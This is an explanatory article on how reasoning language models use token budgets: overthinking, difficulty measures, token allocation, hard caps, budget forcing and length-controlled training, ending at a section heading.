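# Token budgets and difficulty-adaptive reasoning in language models

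## Why reasoning length is controlled, and what difficulty means

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it gives an answer. The length of a trace is measured in tokens, each usually a word or part of a word, and can range from a few dozen to tens of thousands. Long traces have brought large gains in mathematics, programming and science. But they also cost money and take time, and on many questions they don't improve the answer, so developers have built ways to limit their length and, more ambitiously, to match it to the difficulty of the task.

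The basic tool is a token budget, a limit or target for the number of tokens a model uses on one task. A hard cap enforces the budget by stopping generation when the model reaches it. An effort level, such as low or high, roughly guides how many tokens the model uses without setting a number. Hybrid models add a switch between direct mode, in which the model answers with little or no reasoning trace, and reasoning mode, in which it writes a long trace before answering.

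Length costs time because a model writes one token after another. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DyCon*, give the standard formula for the probability of an output $y$ of $T$ tokens, given a question $q$:

$$p(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

Each token $y_t$ depends on the question and on every token before it, so the model must finish each step before starting the next. Longer reasoning costs more because providers charge by the token. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Reasoning models*, developers cannot see the reasoning tokens, but the tokens still take up room in the context window (the text a model can hold at once) and OpenAI bills for them as output. In an example from a post on the company's forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 reasoning tokens and a 300-token answer come to about 3,300 billed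 tokens. At the price in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, 40 dollars per million output tokens, that reply would cost 13 cents, 12 of them for reasoning. At 52.8 tokens per second, the speed *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports for a different Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, the reasoning alone would take 57 seconds. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) reports that waits of tens of seconds before the first word of an answer are routine.

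### Overthinking and underthinking

Overthinking is reasoning that continues after more tokens stop improving the answer. The early evidence came from "o1-like" models, named after OpenAI's o1 (2024). In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several o1-like models and conventional models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" On average, the o1-like models used 1,953% more tokens, or about twenty times as many. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, had the right answer after 39 tokens but wrote 13 solutions, using 901 tokens in total. Later solutions redid the sum in binary and in Roman numerals.

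That sum is an extreme case, but the pattern held on three sets of mathematics problems. When a response contained the right answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time. QwQ also produced more redundant solutions on easier problems. On MATH500, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, it averaged 3.7 solutions per response at levels 1 and 2 and 3.0 at levels 4 and 5. Total tokens still rose with the level, so these models were already adapting their length to the problem, but not by enough.

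Underthinking has two meanings. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the word to mean dropping a promising line of reasoning too early. In its tests, o1-like models spent 225% more tokens on wrong answers than on right ones, and over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the solution. Two other models judged which lines could have done so, and they were right about 82% of the time when the researchers checked them. A response can therefore be very long and still underthought in this sense. In work on budgets, the word more often means too little reasoning on a task that needs it. *Harnessing the Reasoning Economy* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it that way and treats overthinking and underthinking as two results of the same misallocation.

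A single hybrid model can show both faults, wasting tokens on simple questions when it reasons and failing most hard ones when it doesn't. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on hard reasoning tasks and on simple questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. On the simple questions, reasoning mode raised the accuracy of Qwen3-235B-A22B from 96.9% to 98.3%, using an average of 1,632 reasoning tokens. On the hard tasks, it raised accuracy from 18.9% to 55.5%. None of the 33 models did well on both halves of the test.

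Later models still have this problem. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut the reasoning traces of six open models at many points, had the model answer 16 times from each cut, and looked for the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after that cut, and accuracy at the end of the full trace was 9.03 percentage points lower. Picking the highest of many noisy estimates tends to overstate the peak, so the true loss is probably smaller. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) instead looks for the first step at which the model's trial answer matches its final answer, and reports that 41–52% of tokens come after that step across five models.

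Most of this surplus reasoning is only wasted, but some of it makes the answer worse. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, distinguish verbose overthinking, where the model keeps a correct answer while it goes on writing, from harmful overthinking, where it reaches a correct answer and then abandons it. They found a harmful overthinking rate of 0.24 on free-form questions and 0.11 on multiple-choice questions. This suggests that lucky guesses don't explain the early correct answers, because guessing is easiest on multiple-choice questions and would have made the rate higher there.

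The newest models differ in how much they adjust their reasoning length to difficulty. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them, mostly at medium effort, on 125 spatial puzzles that are solved by clicking and dragging on a screen. GPT-6 Astra used 2.3 times as many reasoning tokens on the hardest quarter of the puzzles as on the easiest quarter, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max used at most 1.07 times as many. This ratio correlated strongly with success (r = 0.82), but ten models is a small sample, and a stronger model may simply be better at both solving puzzles and adjusting its reasoning length.

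### Three senses of difficulty

To say that effort should follow difficulty is to assume that difficulty is one quantity. It is at least three.

The most familiar sense of difficulty is how hard people find a task, which school grades and competition levels record. Model-specific difficulty is how often a given model, at a given setting, fails the task. Researchers estimate it from rollouts, which are complete sampled attempts. For example, a model that gets 3 out of 10 right has a failure rate of about 70%. The third sense is how many tokens the model needs. Caldarella and colleagues define this as the shortest stretch of reasoning from which the model can give the correct answer, and leave it undefined for a trace that never reaches that point.

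People solved 94.1% of the spatial puzzles, in about half a minute each. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, using 319 reasoning tokens per attempt. Kimi K3, an open model running at high effort because it has no medium setting, solved 32.0% and wrote 24,015 tokens per attempt. The puzzles are easy for people but hard for Kimi K3, and the length of its traces doesn't measure how much reasoning the puzzles require.

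Trace length is generally a poor measure of how many tokens a problem needs, because overthinking inflates it. A fairer measure is the budget at which accuracy stops rising. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports that this budget ranged from about 1,000 tokens at level 1 of MATH-500 to 7,500 at level 5. Human difficulty levels and token need therefore agree on average, though the average within a level can hide many problems for which the two don't match.

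The difficulty of a question, and the number of tokens needed to answer it, depend partly on the particular attempt. Tu and colleagues measure difficulty at each step by how much of the trace remains to be written. They also had models rate the difficulty after every step, and the ratings tended to fall, with fluctuations. A wrong turn can keep difficulty high or raise it. Guan and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question and found that, for the same model and question, the share of surplus tokens differed by 20 percentage points between one trace and another.

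The most important distinction for token budgets is between failing often and needing more tokens. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 29.6% of the spatial puzzles at its lowest effort level and 74.4% at its highest, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level. The two models fail about equally often at low effort, but extra reasoning helps Claude much more than Gemini, which improves only slightly if at all.

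### The allocation problem

Suppose that there are several questions and a fixed supply of $B$ tokens. Let $p_i(b_i)$ be the probability that the model answers question $i$ correctly when it may spend $b_i$ tokens. The task is to choose the budgets so as to

$$\text{maximise } \sum_i p_i(b_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i b_i \le B.$$

To illustrate a good solution, suppose a model has 12,000 tokens to divide among three questions. On question A, its chance of success reaches 95% at 500 tokens and stays there. On question B, its chance is 20% at 4,000 tokens and 70% at 10,000. On question C, its chance stays at 2% however long it reasons.

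| How the tokens are split | A | B | C | Expected correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 1.17 |
| Most to the likeliest failure | 500 | 4,000 | 7,500 | 0.95 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 1.17 |
| Most to the largest gain | 500 | 10,000 | 0 | 0.95 + 0.70 + 0 = 1.65 |

Equal shares waste 3,500 tokens on A, which was already finished, and 4,000 on C, where more tokens barely help. Ranking the questions by failure rate does no better, since it moves the waste from A to C. The best split gives few tokens to A, the easy question, and none to C, the hopeless one. It leaves 1,500 tokens over, which would add at most 0.02 if used on C. A good split depends on how much each question would gain from more tokens, which can't be determined from a success rate measured at one budget.

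A second form of the same problem suits a service with no fixed total. The service assigns each token a penalty $\lambda$, in units of success probability, and chooses each question's budget separately to maximise $p_i(b_i) - \lambda b_i$. Suppose a correct answer is worth one dollar and tokens cost 40 dollars per million. B is then worth attempting, because 10,000 tokens cost 40 cents and the expected return is 70 cents. If a correct answer is worth only 50 cents, the expected return falls to 35 cents and B should get no tokens. Spending 4,000 tokens on B would lose more than spending 10,000, since they would cost 16 cents for an expected return of 10 cents.

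The two forms are closely linked. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* that average compute use never rises as the penalty per unit of compute increases, so a simple search can find the penalty that fits a given total budget. They measure budgets in sampled answers put to a majority vote, not in tokens, but the questions they plot fall into the same classes as A, B and C. Some are answered correctly with a single sample, some improve steeply with more samples, and some barely improve.

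Question B gains 5 percentage points per thousand tokens over its first 4,000 tokens and more than 8 per thousand over the next 6,000, so an allocator that relied on the early gains would stop too soon. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, found similar S-shaped curves when they varied the token limit of a small mathematics model, with almost no gain up to a threshold, then a steep rise, then a plateau. They model the benefit of $t$ tokens as zero below a threshold $\tau$ and as $\alpha(t-\tau)e^{-\beta(t-\tau)}$ above it. At the optimum, every question that receives tokens has the same marginal gain, equal to a common "shadow price", the $\lambda$ of the second form. Because of the threshold, a question's total benefit must also exceed its total cost, $\lambda t$, or it gets no tokens.

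Whether harder questions should get more tokens therefore depends on where they fall on the difficulty scale. *CODA* (2026), which describes a training method built on token prices, assumes that at any given budget a harder question gains at least as much from extra tokens as an easier one, so budgets should keep rising with difficulty. This assumption is reasonable for A against B but false for C. It can also mislead when tokens are very scarce. In *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), an allocator given the gains in advance assigns tokens to easy questions first, then medium, then hard, because easy questions gain the most per token.

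All of this assumes that the curves are known. Researchers use an oracle, an idealised allocator given every task's outcome and compute use in advance, as an upper reference. A working system lacks this information, and *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024) points out that measuring how much a question would gain from a budget requires running the model on it, possibly with more compute than the system would have chosen to use.

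### When to decide, and who decides

A system can set the token budget before the model starts by estimating the task's difficulty or how many tokens it will need. The estimate may come from the wording of the question or from a probe, a small classifier that predicts a quantity such as likely success from the model's internal activations. A router can then choose between a cheap and an expensive model, or between direct mode and reasoning mode. Deciding this early can avoid generating a reasoning trace at all, but the system has to decide before it can see any of the model's work on the task.

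Early exit ends a reasoning trace during an attempt, once some signal, such as a trial answer that has stopped changing, suggests that more reasoning will not help. A cascade acts after a complete attempt. It first makes an attempt that uses little compute, inspects the answer, and makes another attempt with more compute only if the first seems inadequate, so a hard task uses compute for both.

Guan and colleagues give a logical reason to expect better results from later decisions. A router that chooses between no reasoning and full reasoning is choosing between two extreme caps, and a rule that stops each trace separately can reproduce any cap. The stopping rule therefore cannot do worse if both choose perfectly and the signals require no extra compute, but real signals meet neither condition.

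The user, a router or the model itself may decide how much reasoning a query gets. *Exstill* (2026) describes all three in current products: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let users set an effort or thinking level, GPT-5 routes each request to a fast model or a deeper one, and some open models reason by default. Aggarwal and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect users to pick the right mode for every query. Even when a user chooses a setting, the model still decides how to spread its tokens within it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both ran at medium effort on the spatial puzzles, but only Astra used noticeably more tokens on the hard ones.

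## Hard caps on output length

The simplest way to limit reasoning is a hard cap on output tokens, which commercial interfaces offer as a setting, often called max_tokens. An ordinary reply that reaches the cap loses its last sentences. But a reasoning model writes its answer last, after a marker that closes the reasoning trace, so if it reaches the cap before finishing the trace, the user gets no answer and still pays for every token.

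In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured how often models hit the cap while still reasoning about programming tasks. They tested seven open models from 2025, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and allowed 32,000 tokens per task. Most of the models rarely ran out on short function-writing tasks, but running out was common on harder test sets. For several combinations of model and test set, more than half of the responses reached the cap before the reasoning ended. At the earlier price of $40 per million tokens, each such failure would cost about $1.30.

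A higher cap would probably not have helped most of the traces that ran out of tokens. In 94% of them, the researchers found a loop, which they defined as text repeating at least three times over 2,000 or more characters. Of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and still reached an answer, 99% had no loop. All the models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, and another setting might produce fewer loops.

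### How a shared cap lowers accuracy

When one cap covers the whole output, each token spent on reasoning leaves one fewer for the answer. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the resulting loss by running hybrid models in direct and reasoning modes under the same caps. The main model was Qwen3-8B (April 2025), and the main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math word problems. With a cap of 512 tokens, direct mode got 93.1% of the problems right using an average of 152 tokens, while reasoning mode got 56.9% right using an average of 460. With a cap of 256 tokens, direct mode got 87.5% right and reasoning mode got 18.0%, with 98.6% of the reasoning responses cut off by the cap.

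A short derivation shows where the loss comes from. Let $L$ be the number of tokens the model would write in reasoning mode if it had no cap, and let $F(b)$ be the share of questions for which $L \le b$. Let $\alpha_c$ be the accuracy of the responses that finish and $\alpha_t$ the accuracy of those that the cap cuts off. Every response either finishes or doesn't, so overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how common each is:

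$$\text{Acc}_{\text{reasoning}}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t$$

At 512 tokens, 37.4% of the responses finished, and 99.0% of those were right. Of the rest, 31.8% were right:

$$0.374 \times 99.0\% + 0.626 \times 31.8\% = 37.0\% + 19.9\% = 56.9\%$$

The model was nearly always right when it finished, so cut-off responses account for almost all of the loss. The 99.0% overstates the model's overall accuracy, though, because easier questions tend to have shorter traces. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, about 93% of the responses could finish, and reasoning mode scored 93.1%.

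The 31.8% also reflects generous scoring. A cut-off trace usually contains no stated answer, so the scoring program looked for anything marked as an answer and, if it found nothing, took the last number in the text. A product that showed users only finished answers would have an $\alpha_t$ of zero and an accuracy of 37.0%.

The equation is true of any set of responses, so it was certain to match the observed 56.9%. The useful test is whether figures measured at one cap predict accuracy at another. Nie and colleagues tested this on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems such as working out dates and tracking swapped objects. Figures measured at a 512-token cap predicted accuracy to within 4.3 percentage points at 1,024 tokens and 0.8 points at 2,048. On the competition problems of MATH-500, predictions from 1,024 tokens were off by about 12 points at 2,048, because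 accuracy on cut-off traces rose from 17.8% to 36.5%.

### The budget at which reasoning catches up

Reasoning mode draws level with direct mode at some cap $b^*$, the crossover budget. Writing $D$ for the accuracy of direct mode at that cap, setting the two accuracies equal and solving for $F$ gives

$$F(b^*) = \frac{D - \alpha_t}{\alpha_c - \alpha_t}$$

If cut-off traces yield no correct answers, the share of traces that must finish for reasoning mode to break even is $D / \alpha_c$. For Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, that is 0.931 / 0.990, or about 94%. Because this share is so high, reasoning mode caught up with direct mode only at a cap of about 2,048 tokens, four times the cap at which direct mode levelled off. Even then, reasoning mode used 744 tokens per question to match the accuracy direct mode reached with 153.

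Where direct mode is less accurate, fewer traces need to finish, but the traces also tend to be longer. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy on two harder test sets.

| Cap in tokens | BIG-Bench Hard, direct | BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | MATH-500, direct | MATH-500, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 66.4% | 45.8% | 40.6% | 6.2% |
| 1,024 | 75.1% | 73.6% | 59.8% | 18.0% |
| 2,048 | 75.1% | 86.0% | 68.4% | 54.8% |
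| 4,096 | not tested | not tested | 68.6% | 71.0% |

Reasoning mode takes the lead between 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on BIG-Bench Hard and between 2,048 and 4,096 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 range is uncertain because reasoning mode leads by only 2.4 points at 4,096 tokens, and the same model's scores moved by 5 to 10 points between runs on different hardware. Individual tasks vary more than the averages. Reasoning mode was already 16.4 points ahead at 1,024 tokens on date questions, but still 3.7 points behind at 2,048 on questions about cause and effect.

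Nie and colleagues also argue that the crossover rises with model size, but their evidence is weak. At 512 tokens on GSM8K, direct mode led by 36.2 points for Qwen3-8B and by 77.1 points for Qwen3.5-27B, which finished only 0.7% of its traces. However, the larger model comes from a newer series, and the jump seems to come from that change. Qwen3.5-9B, which is barely bigger than Qwen3-8B, had a gap of 77.7 points, while Qwen3-32B, from the older series, had a gap of 38.3 points on a sample of 120 questions. The median trace was 993 tokens for Qwen3.5-9B and 540 for Qwen3-8B.

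The programming tests even suggest the opposite. Twist and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen3 series ran out of tokens much less often, though with a cap of 32,000 tokens, most of the cases they counted were models stuck in loops. Trace length predicts the crossover better than model size does, and it has to be measured for each model. With a cap of 4,096 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B still scored lower on 200 GSM8K questions in reasoning mode (87.5%) than in direct mode (98.0%).

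### Budget forcing

When a cap on total output stops a model before it answers, it wastes a reasoning trace that may already contain most of a solution. Budget forcing caps only the trace and then makes the model answer. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *s1*, using a 32-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 worked questions. When the trace reaches its limit, the software running the model inserts the end-of-trace marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far.

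The method can also prolong a trace. When the model is about to stop, the software blocks the end marker and inserts the word "Wait". In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry", then rechecks after the inserted "Wait" and finds three. Repeated insertions raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics contest, from 50% to 57%, a gain of two problems out of 30. The score levelled off after about six insertions, and blocking the marker too often sent the model into loops. With two insertions, the model solved one more problem using "Wait" than using "Hmm" or "Alternatively", a difference too small to show that the choice of word matters.

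Later work gives more reason to doubt that longer reasoning is better. *SUBTOKENTEST* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested reasoning models on tasks that depend on single characters, such as reading positions on a map drawn in text. Accuracy rose and then fell as the number of reasoning tokens increased.

Forcibly ending traces is still common, and *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it much as the original did. Some versions end the trace less abruptly. The one in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) makes the end marker more likely once the trace nears 95% of its budget, giving the model a chance to close the trace itself. The method inserts the marker only if the trace reaches the limit.

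*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results, from tests of seven models, six of them from 2026, on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The models averaged 76.9% with no limit, 75.0% when forced to answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning, 71.7% after 1,500 tokens, and 65.5% after 500. Running them with the 4,000-token limit cost 58% as much as running them without a limit. The losses are far smaller than those of Qwen3-8B under a shared cap, but these questions are also easier to answer after stopping early, and the models averaged 53.4% even with no reasoning.

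Forcing a model to stop reasoning can raise its accuracy if it is prone to loops. Twist and colleagues tried eight limits on the reasoning trace, from zero to 28,000 tokens, with a total cap of 32,000. The best limit raised the accuracy of CodeReason-7B by almost 20 points. For Llama-R1-8B, it cut the average number of tokens per correct answer from about 300,000 to 61,000. They picked the best limit for each model after seeing the results, so a service that had to choose beforehand would probably gain less.

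### Separate budgets for the trace and the answer

Budget forcing makes the model answer but doesn't set how many tokens the answer gets. *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) divides the total budget $c$ into $t$ tokens for the trace and $s$ tokens for the answer, so that $c = t + s$. The model starts its answer when it closes the trace itself, or when it reaches $t$ tokens and the software inserts the end marker. In both cases, $s$ tokens are reserved for the answer.

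Reserving tokens for the answer is not enough if the model can't work from an unfinished trace. DeepCoder-14B-Preview, a 2025 programming model, scored below 10% on LiveCodeBench programming problems whenever the total budget was under 4,000 tokens, even with separate budgets for the trace and the answer. Xu and colleagues therefore trained it on interrupted reasoning. In each training rollout, they stopped the trace at 1,000 tokens, allowed another 1,000 for the answer, and rewarded correct answers. The trained model scored 37.3% with these limits and 47.0% when the trace limit was raised to 4,000 tokens. Without a cap, it scored 58.4%, about the same as before training, and used 37% fewer tokens.

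Most of the benefit of training came from the answering step. The researchers showed this by having the trained and untrained versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model share the work on AIME 2024, with 500 tokens for the trace and 1,000 for the answer. The untrained version scored 2.1% on its own and 3.5% when it answered from the trained version's traces. The trained version scored 10.8% when it answered from the untrained version's traces and 13.5% when it answered from its own. With no cap, however, training lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 41.0% to 35.0%.

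Nie and colleagues give the reasoning trace and the answer separate token budgets, without any training. Their cascade tries direct mode first. If the cap later cuts off a reasoning trace, the same model gets that trace in direct mode, with 256 more tokens for the answer. On MATH-500, they compared this method with a cascade in which the trace and the answer share a cap.

| Cap in reasoning mode | Shared with the answer | Separate answer budget |
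|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 55.0% (1,590 tokens used) | 67.2% (1,573 tokens used) |
| 4,096 tokens | 71.8% (2,565 tokens used) | 74.0% (2,401 tokens used) |

In the earlier equation, the separate answer step replaces $\alpha_t$ with a higher accuracy $\alpha_e$, so the gain is $(1 - F(b))(\alpha_e - \alpha_t)$. This gain shrinks as more traces finish. Among questions that went on to reasoning mode, the cap cut off 91% of traces at 2,048 tokens and 55% at 4,096.

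The split method compares less favourably with plain direct mode. With a 2,048-token limit, direct mode scored 68.4%, slightly higher than the split method, and used an average of 585 tokens, little more than a third as many. With a 4,096-token limit, the split method scored 5.4 points higher but used 3.5 times as many tokens. These counts also leave out the trace tokens that the split method reads again as input.

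Leaving too few tokens for the answer can't be the whole problem either. On GSM8K, reserving 256 of the 512 tokens for the answer gave 56.0%, the same score as without a reserve in that experiment. Passing a 256-token trace to direct mode, with another 256 tokens for the answer, raised the score to 67.6%. But direct mode scored 87.0% with 256 tokens and no trace, so including a trace stopped this early lowered the score.

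Nie and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mode, since a model in reasoning mode tends to spend extra tokens on more reasoning instead of an answer. They point to 64 MATH-500 questions on which the trace was still unfinished at 4,096 tokens. Direct mode, working from those traces, got 68.8% right, against 37.5% under the shared cap. But the shared cap cut the model off before it could answer these questions, and the 37.5% comes from answers the scoring program found in the unfinished text. The comparison shows that an answer step helps, but not that the step has to be in direct mode.

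A different model can also give the final answer. Wang and colleagues gave the end of each cut-off trace to Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing any text. With a cap of 1,500 tokens, this raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 75.8%. Jev scored 68.0% without seeing any trace, so some of the improvement probably comes from what it already knew.

### One cap as a guess about difficulty

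A service that caps output length has to choose between direct mode and reasoning mode before the length of the trace is known. Across many questions, the better choice depends largely on the share of traces that will finish within the cap. Using one cap and one mode for every task means assuming that all tasks need about the same amount of reasoning.

That guess mainly hurts accuracy on the hard tasks. In a separate run on MATH-500 with a shared cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B in reasoning mode scored 81.4% on the easiest of the five levels and 21.6% on the hardest. The effect on the newer models also varied by subject. Forcing an answer after 1,500 tokens lowered their average from 95.1% to 94.1% on the medical questions of MedQA, and from 88.3% to 72.9% on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

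A fixed cap can reverse the usual advice to save reasoning for hard problems. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, Qwen3-8B scores 11 points higher on BIG-Bench Hard when it reasons, and about the same in either mode on GSM8K. On MATH-500, where its direct answers are the least accurate of the three, it scores 13.6 points higher when it doesn't reason, because too many of its reasoning traces exceed the cap.

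Setting a high cap for every problem avoids most of these losses and adds no tokens to traces that would have finished under a lower cap. The extra tokens go to long traces, including those stuck in loops, which run all the way to the new limit. How high a cap is worthwhile also depends on the model. In the programming tests, the larger Qwen3 models often kept improving on hard problems as the trace limit rose. On short questions about what a piece of code does, the Qwen3 models gained little after the first few thousand tokens. OpenReason-7B had its best average score with no reasoning trace.

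## Teaching a model to follow a stated budget

Software outside the model enforces a hard cap, so the cap doesn't affect what the model writes until it is enforced. A model told its budget at the start can use a shorter method, skip some rechecking and finish its answer within the limit. The simplest way to do this is to state the budget in the prompt.

### Budgets written in the prompt

Han, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning*, tested this mostly on GPT-4o-mini, a conventional model that they prompted to reason step by step. On one word problem, the model used 258 tokens when the prompt set no budget. When the prompt added "use less than 50 tokens", it used 86 and still got the answer right, but when the budget was cut to 10 tokens, it used 157. Han and colleagues call this rebound "token elasticity". They think the model ignores a limit it can't meet and goes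 back to its usual long reasoning. This explanation fits the lengths they saw, but they did not test it separately.

The TALE method looks for a token budget that is small but not too small. One version counts the tokens the model uses with no budget, states half that number in the prompt, and keeps halving as long as the answer stays right and the output keeps getting shorter. This search assumes that any budget above a sufficient one is also sufficient, which held for 91% of a sample of GSM8K questions. It needs the correct answer and several attempts, so it can't run on a live question, but it can produce training data. Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on the short solutions from the search, used 140 tokens per GSM8K question instead of 242, and its accuracy rose from 77.6% to 78.6%. The fine-tuned model writes briefly without any budget in the prompt, so fine-tuning shortens its reasoning but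 gives the user no control over the length.

At inference time, TALE first asks the model to estimate the minimum number of tokens it needs, then puts that number in the prompt. Across six sets of math problems, this cut GPT-4o-mini's average output from 461 tokens to 149 and its accuracy from 83.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy fell most on college-level problems, from 78% to 70%. The one reasoning model tested, o3-mini, lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on the same problems and used 42% fewer tokens.

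### Rewarding the right length

A prompt relies on whatever sense of length the model already has. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained that sense directly with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at each question and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each question, with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000, and scored each attempt by

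$$r_{\text{exact}} = c - \alpha\,|n^* - n|$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $n^*$ is the requested length, $n$ is the actual length, and $\alpha$ is 0.0003. An output that is 1,000 tokens too long or too short lowers the reward by 0.3.

A second version treats the request as a maximum:

$$r_{\text{max}} = c \times \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n^* - n) + \delta,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The clip function keeps the value between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ is 0.5, so a correct answer that uses exactly its budget scores 0.5. Shorter correct answers score more and longer ones score less. Because $c$ multiplies the rest, a wrong answer scores zero at any length. The table shows both rewards for a request of 2,000 tokens.

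| Tokens used | Exact, right answer | Exact, wrong answer | Maximum, right answer | Maximum, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The exact version penalizes a model for finishing early. A model that solves a problem in 500 tokens when asked for 3,000 loses 0.75 of its reward, so it learns to pad its answers. The maximum version removes that incentive, but it still gives a correct answer some reward until the answer runs 1,667 tokens over, whatever the budget. A correct 2,000-token answer to a 512-token request therefore scores 0.05. Aggarwal and Welleck made the reward fall gradually instead of cutting it off sharply because training needs small improvements in length to change the reward.

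They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 700 steps for the exact version and 120 more for the maximum version. On AIME 2025, the exact version scored 12.3% when asked for 1,024 tokens and 22.5% in the main comparison, presumably at 3,600 tokens, the largest budget they tested. The maximum version scored 11.9% and 21.5%. Across four sets of mathematics problems, the maximum version averaged 46.2% using about 720 tokens and 48.5% using about 870, while the exact version averaged 41.2% using about 760. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing.

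Length control had little effect on accuracy. A version of the same model trained with a similar length limit, but without length instructions, scored 25.4% on AIME 2025. Averaged over all the mathematics sets, the exact version scored about one point lower than this baseline, and the maximum version matched it.

On mathematics, the exact version's average output length was within about 3% of the requested length, but overshoots and undershoots cancel in that average. The root-mean-square error, which counts both, was 18%. Another 500 training steps cut it to 10%, with a slight loss of accuracy at the larger budgets.

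The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a larger model with L1's rewards. Training used the exact reward for about 300 steps, then the maximum reward for about 100, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

### Reminders of what remains

A model that sees its budget only at the start has to keep track of how much it has written. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removes this need by having the software insert a special token each time the model uses another eighth of its budget. Each token stands for the fraction of the budget left, such as three eighths, so the same small set of tokens works for any budget.

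The model first has to learn what the reminders mean. Wen and colleagues took about 41,000 worked solutions and set each one's budget to its length, rounded up to the next multiple of 50. They put the budget in the prompt and the reminders in the solution, then fine-tuned the model on these examples. Because the budget was nearly always slightly larger than the solution's length, the model also learned to stop when it was done instead of padding.

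Reinforcement learning followed, first with a budget of 6,000 tokens, then with 4,000, 3,000 and 2,000, and finally with a mixture. A right answer earned 0.7, correct formatting earned 0.15, and length earned up to 0.15 more:

$$0.15 \times \max\left(1 - \gamma\left(\frac{B - n}{B}\right)^2,\ 0\right)$$

$B$ is the budget and $n$ the number of tokens used. The factor $\gamma$ is 1 for responses within the budget and 16 for longer ones. Using half the budget therefore incurs a penalty of 0.04, while exceeding it by a quarter incurs the full penalty of 0.15. The overrun that incurs the full penalty grows with the budget, from 500 tokens at a budget of 2,000 to 2,500 at a budget of 10,000, whereas in L1 it is the same at every budget.

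The next table gives the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500.

| Budget in tokens | Finished within budget | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 97.2% | 87.4% |

The 2,000-token budget is the most demanding test, because many MATH-500 solutions would fit within the larger budgets anyway. A fifth of the responses exceeded it, so the software cut them off and forced an answer. The final stage, which used a mixture of budgets, made overruns more common. Before it, 86.8% of responses finished within 2,000 tokens.

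On MATH-500 and another set of competition problems, BudgetThinker was on average 4.2 points more accurate than the original model under the same limits. There was almost no gain on AIME 2024, where BudgetThinker scored 16.3% and the original model 14.8% with 2,000 tokens, and both scored 28.9% with 10,000. Wen and colleagues suggest that such hard problems need long solutions. Reminders at each eighth of the budget worked better than no reminders or reminders every 50 or 250 tokens.

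Seed-OSS, an open model, has a similar mechanism. *HRBench* (2026) prompts it to pause during its reasoning and note how many tokens it has used and how many remain. The model writes this note itself, so the note is only as accurate as the model's count.

### Steering with a length predictor

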